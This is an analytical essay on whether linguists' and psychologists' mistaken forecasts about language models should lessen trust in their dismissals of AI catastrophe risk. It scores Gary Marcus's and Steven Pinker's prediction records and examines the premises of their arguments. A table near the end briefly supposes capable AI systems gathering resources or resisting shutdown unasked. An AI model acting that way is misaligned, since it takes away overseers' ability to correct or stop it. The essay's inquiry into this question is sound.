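# Failed predictions about language models and the weight of cognitive scientists' views on AI risk

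## The question and the people it concerns

Since about 2019, large language models, which are computer programs that write text, have divided the people who study the human mind. Several well-known linguists, psychologists and cognitive scientists said publicly that the programs could not do certain things, or that progress would soon stall, and later versions did many of those things. Some of these scientists also say that AI will not cause a catastrophe. The press asks for their opinion on both subjects, so readers have a practical reason to wonder whether mistakes about the programs are grounds for trusting these people less about the danger.

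The question is how much less weight we should give a person's dismissal of catastrophic AI risk if that person misjudged what language models could do. The reduction may be zero. Answering this question does not settle whether AI is dangerous, since someone who was wrong about language models in 2019 can still be right about the danger in 2026.

Capability skepticism is the view that language models cannot do some task or kind of thinking, or will not do it soon. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction. A dismissal is a stated judgment that this risk is negligible or not worth serious concern. Denying that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is not a dismissal, because the person may still expect AI to kill a great many people, or to kill everyone later.

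The weight of a person's view is how far it moves a listener's own probability estimate. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, then drops to 6 on hearing that a psychologist she respects thinks it negligible. His opinion had a weight of four percentage points. If she then learns that he badly underrated language models and settles at 8, his opinion has lost half its weight. If it had lost all its weight, she would return to 10. To go above 10, she would have to believe that his opinions on the subject are reliably wrong, and a few failed predictions are poor evidence for that.

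Real cases are messier because people usually hear the arguments along with the opinion. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania wrote that his views had shifted quite a bit after talking to the psychologist Steven Pinker and to Robin Hanson, "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive". ("Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.) Presumably some of that shift came from their arguments, which Hanania could check for himself, and some came from his high opinion of the two men, which is the only part that counts as weight.

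### Why linguists and psychologists were asked

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers and on mathematics and programming problems with results that a computer can check. They may also connect it to tools such as a web browser. An agent is a model that uses such tools to work through a task over many steps.

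Nobody writes the rules of grammar into a language model, which is a large part of why linguists took an interest. Linguists study how sentences are put together, what they mean and how children come to speak. Cognitive scientists study perception, memory, learning and reasoning, and borrow from psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. When language models began to produce fluent paragraphs, journalists wanted to know whether the models understood them, and linguists and cognitive scientists had spent their careers studying what it takes to understand a sentence. Their training did not usually cover pathogens, computer security or warfare.

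Some of them had also taken sides long before. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small neural network, an ancestor of today's models, that learned the past tense of English verbs from examples. Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, arguing that the network got the facts of English wrong and that speakers rely on rules. Gary Marcus wrote his doctorate under Pinker. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton and Rumelhart were co-authors of the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the method developers still use to adjust the numbers inside a language model. The quarrel over ChatGPT therefore continued a dispute more than thirty years old, and several participants had their reputations at stake.

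### The people

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language, gave his view of AI catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He compared the fear of machines seizing power to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, would swoop down and carry off our cattle. He also doubted language models, and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander lists doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in an open reply to him from autumn 2026. Pinker's recent position is milder. The subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) grants that "the dangers of AI are real" and warns that doomerism may be counterproductive, and that of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) promises to distinguish AI safety from AI doom. According to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admits that he underestimated how capable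 language models would become. He also takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unchecked agents seriously, according to the same report, but holds that talk of extinction does nothing to prevent them.

Marcus, a cognitive psychologist formerly at New York University, has published many dated claims about what language models cannot do. Alexander recounts that in 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. His position on catastrophic risk is hard to classify. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the scenario and complained that nobody had carefully explained how a superintelligent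 machine with bad motives would wipe out humanity. Yet he also wrote that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, and that the power AI companies are now accumulating is itself highly dangerous. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

Noam Chomsky founded modern generative linguistics, which treats grammar as a system of rules with a strong inborn basis. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of March 2023, he argued with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain, and that they would learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. He feared harm to science and ethics and did not address extinction.

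The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. It describes a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. In March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Bender and her co-authors replied that an imagined apocalypse was distracting people from harms already under way. She has also objected to how the press chooses its experts. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which people from the industry count as experts and critics as mere sceptics.

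Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, works on analogy and abstraction. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) includes her remark that human words such as "thinking" and "understanding" often mislead when people apply them to computers. Her remark is about the systems, and the columnist drew the conclusion about extinction himself.

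Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how children learn. In 2023 she and two colleagues reported things that children can do and models "cannot (yet)", such as working out new causal relations. The "yet" makes this one of the more careful statements in the dispute. In *Science* in March 2025, she, Henry Farrell and others argued that large models are a cultural technology, comparable to print or markets, and that treating them as agents with minds of their own is a mistake. Their argument undercuts stories about a machine that wants power, but it does not include an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

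Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, publicly changed his mind about AI. In June 2022 he showed in *The Economist* that GPT-3 gave solemn answers to nonsense questions, and called it clueless about being clueless. That month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) described an email exchange about GPT-3 in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Overall, Pinker, Marcus, Hofstadter and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more impressed by its blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. A year later Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI could conceivably destroy humanity.

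Hinton took his first degree in experimental psychology before turning to neural networks, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Prospect reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* this estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton has also made a well-known forecast about radiologists that proved wrong.

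### Two axes

Knowing what someone expected of language models doesn't settle what they say about catastrophe. At least one person holds each of the four combinations of high or low capability and high or low risk. The clearest example of someone who rates capability high and risk low comes from outside cognitive science. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human range. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he put the chance of extinction by AI in the same category as the chance that aliens land tomorrow.

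| | Dismisses catastrophe, or has done so | Warns of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted the models | Pinker (2018), Bender, Mitchell | Hofstadter (since 2023) |
| Credits the models with great ability | Kaplan | Hinton |

Three of the eight do not fit in the table. Marcus doubted the models and rejects extinction by 2030, but he says too much about other large dangers to be counted as simply dismissing the risk. Chomsky and Gopnik doubted that the models think as people do, but gave no view on catastrophe in those works. The other five need dates because some of them have changed their views. Pinker concedes more on both axes in 2026 than he did in 2018, and Hofstadter has moved from one column to the other.

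The table also groups together different kinds of doubt. Some people said that a model would fail at a task, which anyone can check by giving the task to a newer model. Bender claims that the programs have no access to meaning however well they perform, and a better score does not refute that. The question of whether someone's views should lose weight applies most strongly to people who made checkable claims that proved wrong and who also dismiss the risk. They are a smaller group than the phrase "AI skeptics" suggests.

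### What the models can do in late 2026

The tasks that early models failed are now trivial for language models. The best evidence of their progress is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses it to formalise proofs,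 settled that question. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

It is less clear how much credit Claude deserves. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances using some mathematics he had not mastered. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, has not decided what to do. Alexander's claim that an internal OpenAI model had "solved Navier-Stokes", the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, is too broad, since Hindustan Times describes the result as covering a version in which an outside force pushes the fluid. The models' abilities also remain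 uneven. In a newsletter from Thanksgiving week 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks highly of their abilities, called them remarkably bad at writing.

### Two rival answers

One answer is that the errors are a relevant track record. A person who looked at GPT-2 or GPT-3 and misjudged what would follow has given some evidence of how well they predict AI, and dismissing catastrophe is also a prediction about AI. Alexander makes a version of this argument against Pinker, who, he writes, seems to have found further progress implausible at each new generation of models.

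The rival answer is that the two questions are separate. Whether a program can add trophies depends on language and learning, while whether AI could kill billions of people also depends on weapons, disease, institutions and war. On this view a person can be wrong about the first and sound on the second, so Kaplan's combination of opinions is at least coherent. Marcus relies on a similar separation when he says there is little reason to think that people at the AI companies have broad expertise about the world beyond their technical work. But the separation also limits the skeptics' authority. If knowing about language and learning tells us little about catastrophe, then neither a linguist's failed predictions nor her standing in the field bears on whether she is right to dismiss the risk.

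## What counts as a prediction record, and what the critics' records show

Anyone who wants to hold failed predictions against a person first has to find out how often their predictions failed. A track record is a person's dated, checkable claims, scored against what happened. Arguments about AI skeptics usually rest instead on two or three quotations that looked foolish after a later model came out.

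### What a usable record needs

A claim counts as a prediction only if it has a date and could turn out to be false. "Language models don't understand what they write" has no date, and people disagree about what would refute it. "No language model will pass the American bar exam before 2025" would have counted, and it would have been wrong. Many of the best-known misses fall between these two examples, because the critic described a fault in an existing program and only hinted that it would last. Opponents then treat the hint as a forecast and count it as wrong.

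The sample also has to be complete, or at least fair. Suppose a critic has made twenty claims about AI, and a listener wonders whether he is a good forecaster, wrong 30 percent of the time, or a bad one, wrong 60 percent of the time. She picks three of his claims at random and finds all three wrong. This would happen 21.6 percent of the time with a bad forecaster and 2.7 percent of the time with a good one, so the evidence favours "bad" by eight to one. But if an opponent of the critic chose the three claims because they were wrong, she learns almost nothing from them about which kind of forecaster he is, since a good forecaster who makes twenty claims will get at least three wrong about 96 percent of the time, and a bad one almost always will.

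Scorers should fix their rule before looking at the results. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that never happened scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36. Critics of AI rarely state probabilities, so people who collect their misses tend to treat every one as a statement of certainty. These collectors also decide afterwards what a vague phrase such as "hitting a wall" meant.

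A forecaster's score means little without a comparison. Someone who predicts every day that it won't rain in Cairo will nearly always be right, but her record doesn't show that she can forecast the weather in Glasgow. Errors need a comparison too, because forecasters in general underestimated AI progress, and a skeptic's error may be one that almost everyone made.

### The trophy question

Marcus has the best-documented record of any skeptic, and his trophy question shows how much interpretation goes into one famous failed prediction. Marcus gave GPT-2 a series of unfinished sentences, nine of which Alexander reprints. In the one about trophies, GPT-2 gave a total of five instead of three. Alexander's open letter to Pinker dates the question to 2022, but his 2022 post *My Bet* traces it to January 2020.

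Alexander put the same nine openings to a newer version of GPT-3. It answered "three" to the trophy question and got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the judge is. One doubtful answer was Spanish, as the language spoken fluently by a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey. Alexander defended it by arguing that Americans do not tell each other they are fluent in English. He then tried six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed in a later article co-written by Marcus, and gave the newer version four and a half out of six.

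This makes Marcus's prediction seem clearer than it was. He was right that GPT-2 could not do the sums. He called the program an experiment in learning everything from data, without built-in structure. He wrote that the experiment had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. His implied forecast was that larger models of the same type would keep making such mistakes. That forecast did badly on these particular questions, but Marcus gave it no date or number.

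Alexander, by contrast, bet on the opposite forecast. He had written that a few months of research would probably fix the silly mistakes of DALL-E, an OpenAI program that draws pictures from descriptions. A reader called Vitor replied that a true fix would require solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence, and the two made a three-year bet. The bet became famous, but Marcus was not a party to it. Although the two had agreed on terms, the result was still disputed. Alexander claimed victory within months, but professional human raters who looked at the pictures disagreed, and he could not claim it again until 2025, with a newer image generator.

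Alexander was careful not to overstate what his tests proved. He compared GPT-3 with ELIZA, a crude early chatbot, and noted that a programmer could fix every flaw users complained of, one by one, without giving ELIZA any real intelligence. Marcus makes the same point in his own defence, arguing that fixing one example does not fix the whole class of error. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he looked back at 2024 and wrote that the weak spots he had named in a 2001 book persisted, including factual accuracy, reasoning and compositionality (the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts).

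This reply is partly fair. Developers could have trained the trophy answer into the model, which is why Alexander also tried similar questions of his own. But "reasoning" covers so many tasks that models will always fail at some of them, so a claim that holds as long as one failure remains is almost impossible to refute. To make it checkable, Marcus would have to forecast an error rate, for instance that models will get more than one in ten new questions of a given kind wrong in 2027.

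Another of his defences concerns the kind of system that passed. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his complaint that AI companies no longer rely on language models alone. He says that since late 2023 they have wrapped the models in conventional computer code, which is the hybrid he recommended in a March 2022 essay, and that nobody will admit it. This surrounding code is called a harness. It passes information to the model, carries out the model's requests, and controls permissions and memory. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code that make up the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model makes a request and the program executes it.

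If Marcus is right about this, some of the recent successes count partly in his favour. The 98.4 percent figure is weak support, though, because it measures lines of code, and the model's internal numbers hardly appear in such a count, however much they contribute to the results. The argument also doesn't apply to the trophies, because the version of GPT-3 that added them up in 2022 had no harness. On the fairest reading, Marcus was right that companies would find conventional code useful, but wrong about how much models would be able to do without it.

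### Three counts of Marcus's predictions

One can keep citing single examples indefinitely, so it makes sense to count predictions instead. Marcus has counted his own. He made seven for 2024 and judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, an OpenAI model announced that December. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version now looked closer to the truth, giving partial marks where the answer was mixed.

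| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Marcus's mark | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 1 | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (advantage that rivals cannot copy) | 1 | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 |
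| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 |

Habryka allowed that a reasonable person might reach four, or at a stretch five. Inverting a prediction is a good way to spot claims that could hardly have failed, but it is harsh on predictions that give a range. Marcus forecast "seven to ten" models at GPT-4's level when there were about two. More than twenty reached that level, so his range was wrong, but he was right that such models would become common.

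Marcus and Habryka disagreed most sharply over whether 2024 had brought a massive advance. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and Habryka considered them the biggest advance in years. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick, that it had not appeared, and that he deserved credit for predicting this when most people thought it was imminent. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, support his claim about what most people expected. In January 2024, traders put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before January 2025 at 76 percent. Marcus was therefore more accurate than the traders on the bracketed part of his prediction, which concerned GPT-5, but wrong on the part outside the brackets, which concerned a massive advance. The two men would have avoided the dispute if they had agreed in January which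 part would decide the outcome.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later he reported that sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions were correct. If "high confidence" means about 90 percent, about fifteen should have been correct, so by his own scoring his confidence was about right. But in nine of the seventeen, he predicted that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak American regulation. Someone who knew only that one year in AI usually resembles the last would have scored well on those nine. Another item combines three predictions he had made elsewhere.

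Some of Marcus's forecasts were bolder. He predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and the number makes that forecast a real test. He also predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, after Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of that year. Marcus plainly beat Musk, but his score of sixteen out of seventeen does not show whether he beat an ordinary well-informed forecaster.

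David Goldblatt tried to avoid the sampling problem by scoring everything. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, he used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022, and to score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that evidence could settle, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault, and security holes in AI products were among the topics on which the two models' verdicts agreed. His forecasts that the AI market would crash were wrong.

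In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a reader quoted the project's notice that all verdicts were "LLM-scored, not human-verified". Goldblatt accepted the criticism and invited people to check the claims themselves. He explained that Claude had produced the main figures using its own judgment, without a published table of evidence, while ChatGPT had cross-checked the claims more cautiously against documents from the AI companies. Another reader doubted that company blogs would ever confirm an unflattering claim. Goldblatt admitted that he had no clean answer to the circularity of using language models to score claims about language models.

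A total of this kind would mislead even if every claim were marked correctly. ChatGPT sorted Marcus's 2,218 claims into 164 themes, which suggests that many of them repeat one another, and a writer who says a hundred times that models hallucinate can be credited with a hundred successes. One reader wanted to mark down small true claims when Marcus used them to support a large false one. That would be difficult to do fairly, but it addresses the main complaint against him. His critics mostly grant that the models make mistakes, but they object to his conclusion that the approach was nearing its limits.

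The three counts cover different years, so they cannot simply be averaged. All three show that Marcus has been reliable in predicting the models' faults, since models kept hallucinating as he said they would. Marcus and Habryka disagree about how much the models improved despite this, and capability skepticism is mainly a view about improvement. Marcus therefore deserves considerable trust when he says a current product has a fault, but less when he predicts how long the fault will last or how much it will hold the technology back.

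### Forecasts about machines and forecasts about money

Goldblatt's result also shows why it is a mistake to put every claim into one total. Marcus has made many predictions about companies' prices and profits and the mood of investors. A model can be extremely capable while the firm that built it loses money, especially if rivals can build one just as good. His forecast that nobody would have much of a moat came true when many firms built strong models, so it fits badly with the idea that the technology had stalled.

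Economists could expect a crash without doubting the technology. During the market fall of November 2026, Jared Bernstein pointed out in *AI Bubble Update* that railroads, electricity and the internet had all led to financial bubbles. Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, called AI "a remarkable technology" but thought its shares were overpriced. He was less sure of this than he had been about American housing twenty years earlier. Marcus's financial forecasts are therefore weak evidence of whether he understands what models can do, and even weaker evidence about catastrophic AI risk. The only connection is that a lasting shortage of money would slow the building of larger models.

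Financial forecasts are also especially sensitive to when they are scored. In August 2025, after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, a *Fortune* article, that the backlash against AI was "validating" what Marcus had said for years. By March 2026, Goldblatt's models rated the crash forecasts wrong. Marcus had already partly conceded the point at the start of 2025, when he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI far more money than he expected.

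*A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that shares tied to data centres fell steeply on 5 November. A week later Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. On 13 November Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, recalled that he had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He listed six-month falls of 29 percent for Nvidia, 35 percent for Oracle and 54 percent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and said they looked to him like a bubble popping. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, wrote that it "pretty much looks like game over" for the bubble.

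The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, stood at about 24,924 on the morning of the 13th, according to *Wall St slides as Nvidia overhang weighs on tech* (2026). On the morning of 25 November it was 8 percent lower, at about 22,834, and the narrower Nasdaq 100 had briefly fallen 20 percent below its record. The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4% as AI rout, fresh Trump tariffs spook Wall St* (2026) reported that shares of Anthropic, which had just joined the stock market, had closed below their opening offer price of $83. Anyone scoring Marcus's predictions that day would have rated them highly.

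Six days later the Nasdaq closed at about 24,800, almost exactly where it had been when he announced the unraveling. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported that the index was up almost 7 percent for the year and that Anthropic's shares were at $110.76, a third above the offer price. Nvidia was still about 34 percent below its October record. As of 1 December, the forecast was right about Nvidia, wrong about Anthropic, and unresolved for the market as a whole.

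Marcus had made an earlier prediction, at the end of 2025, that people would remember that year as the "peak bubble", and judging it depends just as much on the choice of company. Oracle fits the prediction, since by his figures it had lost about 61 percent since September 2025, but Nvidia's shares reached their record in October 2026.

A forecaster can also get the result right for the wrong reasons. Marcus had argued for years that AI companies could not make enough profit to keep buying chips, and investors in November did worry about returns on AI spending. But they were also reacting to events that no theory of language models predicts: new tariffs, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and Huang's departure. Huang left after scrutiny of his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Marcus deserves some credit for seeing that the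 industry leaned too heavily on Nvidia's money, but much less than the size of the fall would suggest.

Timing is part of a financial forecast as well, since investors lose money by being right too soon. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) recalls that the fund manager Joshua Brown wrote of an "AI bubble" in February 2023, when Nvidia's shares cost $22. The shares later reached $244, and even after falling by a third they were worth about seven times their February 2023 price.

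Some of Marcus's financial claims have no deadline. In 2023 he first suggested that OpenAI might someday be seen as "the WeWork of AI", after the office-rental company whose value collapsed, and at the end of 2024 he listed this as unconfirmed. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports that he repeated the comparison on television in late 2026. Without a deadline, nobody can mark him wrong while OpenAI survives, and he could still claim a success if it failed in 2035. A sensible score would leave such claims out.

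### People who leave little to score

All this is possible only because Marcus publishes so much and puts dates on much of it. Pinker does not issue yearly lists of forecasts. Alexander, an opponent, chose Pinker's remarks about language models because they had turned out to be wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often Pinker errs. Pinker's reported admission that he underestimated the models is better evidence, since he has no reason to exaggerate his own mistakes. It establishes that he was wrong about something important, but not how often he is wrong or whether he did worse than other psychologists or the public.

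His statements about catastrophe are harder still to score. Neither the comparison with jet planes carrying off cattle nor Kaplan's remark about aliens includes a date or a probability. Marcus (2026) is little more precise. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he calls the work of the leading companies "incredibly dangerous" but says that he does not worry too much about extinction, which could mean he puts the chance at one in twenty or one in a million.

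Numerical forecasts would be of limited help, because nobody would be alive to score them after an extinction. If we round Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade down to exactly 10 percent and spread the risk evenly over the ten years, the chance of five years without extinction is about 95 percent, compared with 100 percent for someone who thinks there is no risk. A listener who began by trusting the two equally should, after five such years, favour the person who sees no risk by about 51 to 49. Survival so far is therefore very weak evidence for those who dismiss the danger over those who warn of it.

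People on both sides would be easier to judge if they forecast smaller events that should come before a catastrophe. Marcus did this once, when he gave low confidence to the possibility of a large cyberattack in 2025 in which generative AI played an important part. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible could forecast how many people AI-assisted attacks will kill by 2030, or how often companies will lose control of their own agents. Without such forecasts, Pinker's success rate on AI risk can't be measured. His critics can still point to specific errors, but how much each one matters depends on whether his case against catastrophe relied on it.

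## When a failed prediction removes a premise from an argument about risk

An argument loses a premise when one of the claims it rests on turns out to be false, no matter who made the argument. Suppose a columnist writes that AI will never be dangerous because no program will ever write working computer code. Programs now do this, so her argument has lost its support. Loss of credibility is a separate matter, because it is a judgment about the columnist and also affects her unchecked claims.

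The columnist may still be right about the danger, for some reason she did not give.

The failed claim must also have supported the conclusion. One way to check is to remove the claim and see whether the rest of the argument still makes sense. Pinker's comparison of AI with jet planes passes this test. He granted that jets fly better than eagles and denied that this superiority gives them an appetite for cattle. The comparison doesn't depend on AI being weak, so it is as strong or weak today as it was in 2018.

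A rough calculation shows how much one failed claim can weaken an argument that AI risk is low. Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, both dismiss the risk, and both think there is only a 5 percent chance that AI will become much more capable than people. Anna thinks such an AI would have a 30 percent chance of acting against us in ways its makers could not stop and, if it did, a 20 percent chance of killing on a vast scale. Ben's estimates for these are 5 percent and 2 percent. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk of catastrophe of 0.3 percent for Anna and 0.005 percent for Ben.

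Suppose both decide that highly capable AI is 90 percent likely. Both risks rise eighteenfold, Anna's to 5.4 percent, or about one in nineteen, and Ben's to 0.09 percent, still less than one in a thousand. Although they were equally wrong about the technology, Ben can still call the risk negligible, but Anna hardly can. However, if a more capable AI would also be harder to stop, Ben has to raise his other two numbers as well.

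### Five claims behind the dismissals

The exchange between Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026 is the fullest case to test. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in his open letter, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous. His leading example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips that uses up everything, including human bodies, as raw material.

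Alexander counted four arguments in the letter and set out to answer them in order. The first, which he quotes, concerns the nature of intelligence. IT之家 reports other points from the letter: that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, that the paperclip story assumes a system madly pursuing a single goal, and that the real dangers should be addressed through careful safety engineering. Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with a long essay in Quillette.

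Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict in Rand's voice, observes that both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it. They disagree much more about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance at between one in five and one in three.

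Pinker, Marcus and others who reject the risk of extinction draw on five main claims, and only some of these concern capability.

| Claim | Does it concern capability? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress will soon stall | Yes | Each generation of models does more than the last |
| Intelligence is not one quantity that developers can scale up | Mostly | Models improve at unrelated tasks together and pass people at most of them |
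| Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | No | Capable systems gather resources or resist shutdown when nobody asked them to |
| Engineers build safety in | No | Companies release systems they cannot control |
| No credible path leads from superintelligence to extinction | Partly | Specialists in disease, weapons or war find a plan that would work |

### Progress and the measurement of intelligence

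In the argument that Alexander quotes, Pinker objects that people who expect doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull humans, clever humans and AI to a superintelligence that knows everything. He replies that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

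Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will eventually become more intelligent than us. He adds that Pinker has resisted this conclusion at every stage. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker already doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would keep failing at problems like the trophy question. In 2023 he pointed out that models at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

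Alexander uses these statements in two ways. First, he draws a conclusion about the models. People have repeatedly expected progress to stop at the current generation, and it has repeatedly continued, so we should expect the next generation to be better too. This argument would be just as good if three strangers had made the three statements. Second, he needles Pinker by congratulating him on having started early, which affects only how far we should trust Pinker.

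The 2023 statement is the least damaging of the three, because a technology can improve enormously without improving exponentially. "Exponentially" also has no clear meaning for many abilities. Reasoning, for example, has no natural unit, so the same progress can look like a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another. Pinker's example from that year has held up much worse than his forecast.

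The models' progress has refuted the claim that they would stall at roughly the level of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4, so any dismissal of the risk that rested on this claim has lost its premise. The models may still stall later. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to think it will happen at any particular point, such as just below human ability. By the same reasoning, he has no compelling reason to place the ceiling far above human ability. This uncertainty is worse for people who dismiss the risk, because they need the ceiling to be low, while thinking that it may well be high is enough reason to worry.

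The claim that intelligence is not a single quantity is harder to judge. Alexander begins with IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, which Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. Someone who knew how two models ranked on this factor could predict most of the difference between their scores on any of the tests.

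This is good evidence that the next model will be better at nearly everything, but weaker evidence that intelligence is one thing. A developer with more money trains a larger model on more text of every kind, so the model's skills would improve together even if they had nothing in common. Similarly, rich countries have more dentists and more violinists than poor ones, even though dentistry and playing the violin are different skills.

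Alexander can accept this because his argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. He recalls a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argued that machines can never be larger than people because size is not a single quantity. A snake, for instance, is much longer than a person but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander also admits that today's models are better than people at many tasks and worse at others, but he expects even their weakest skills to surpass ours as the models keep improving.

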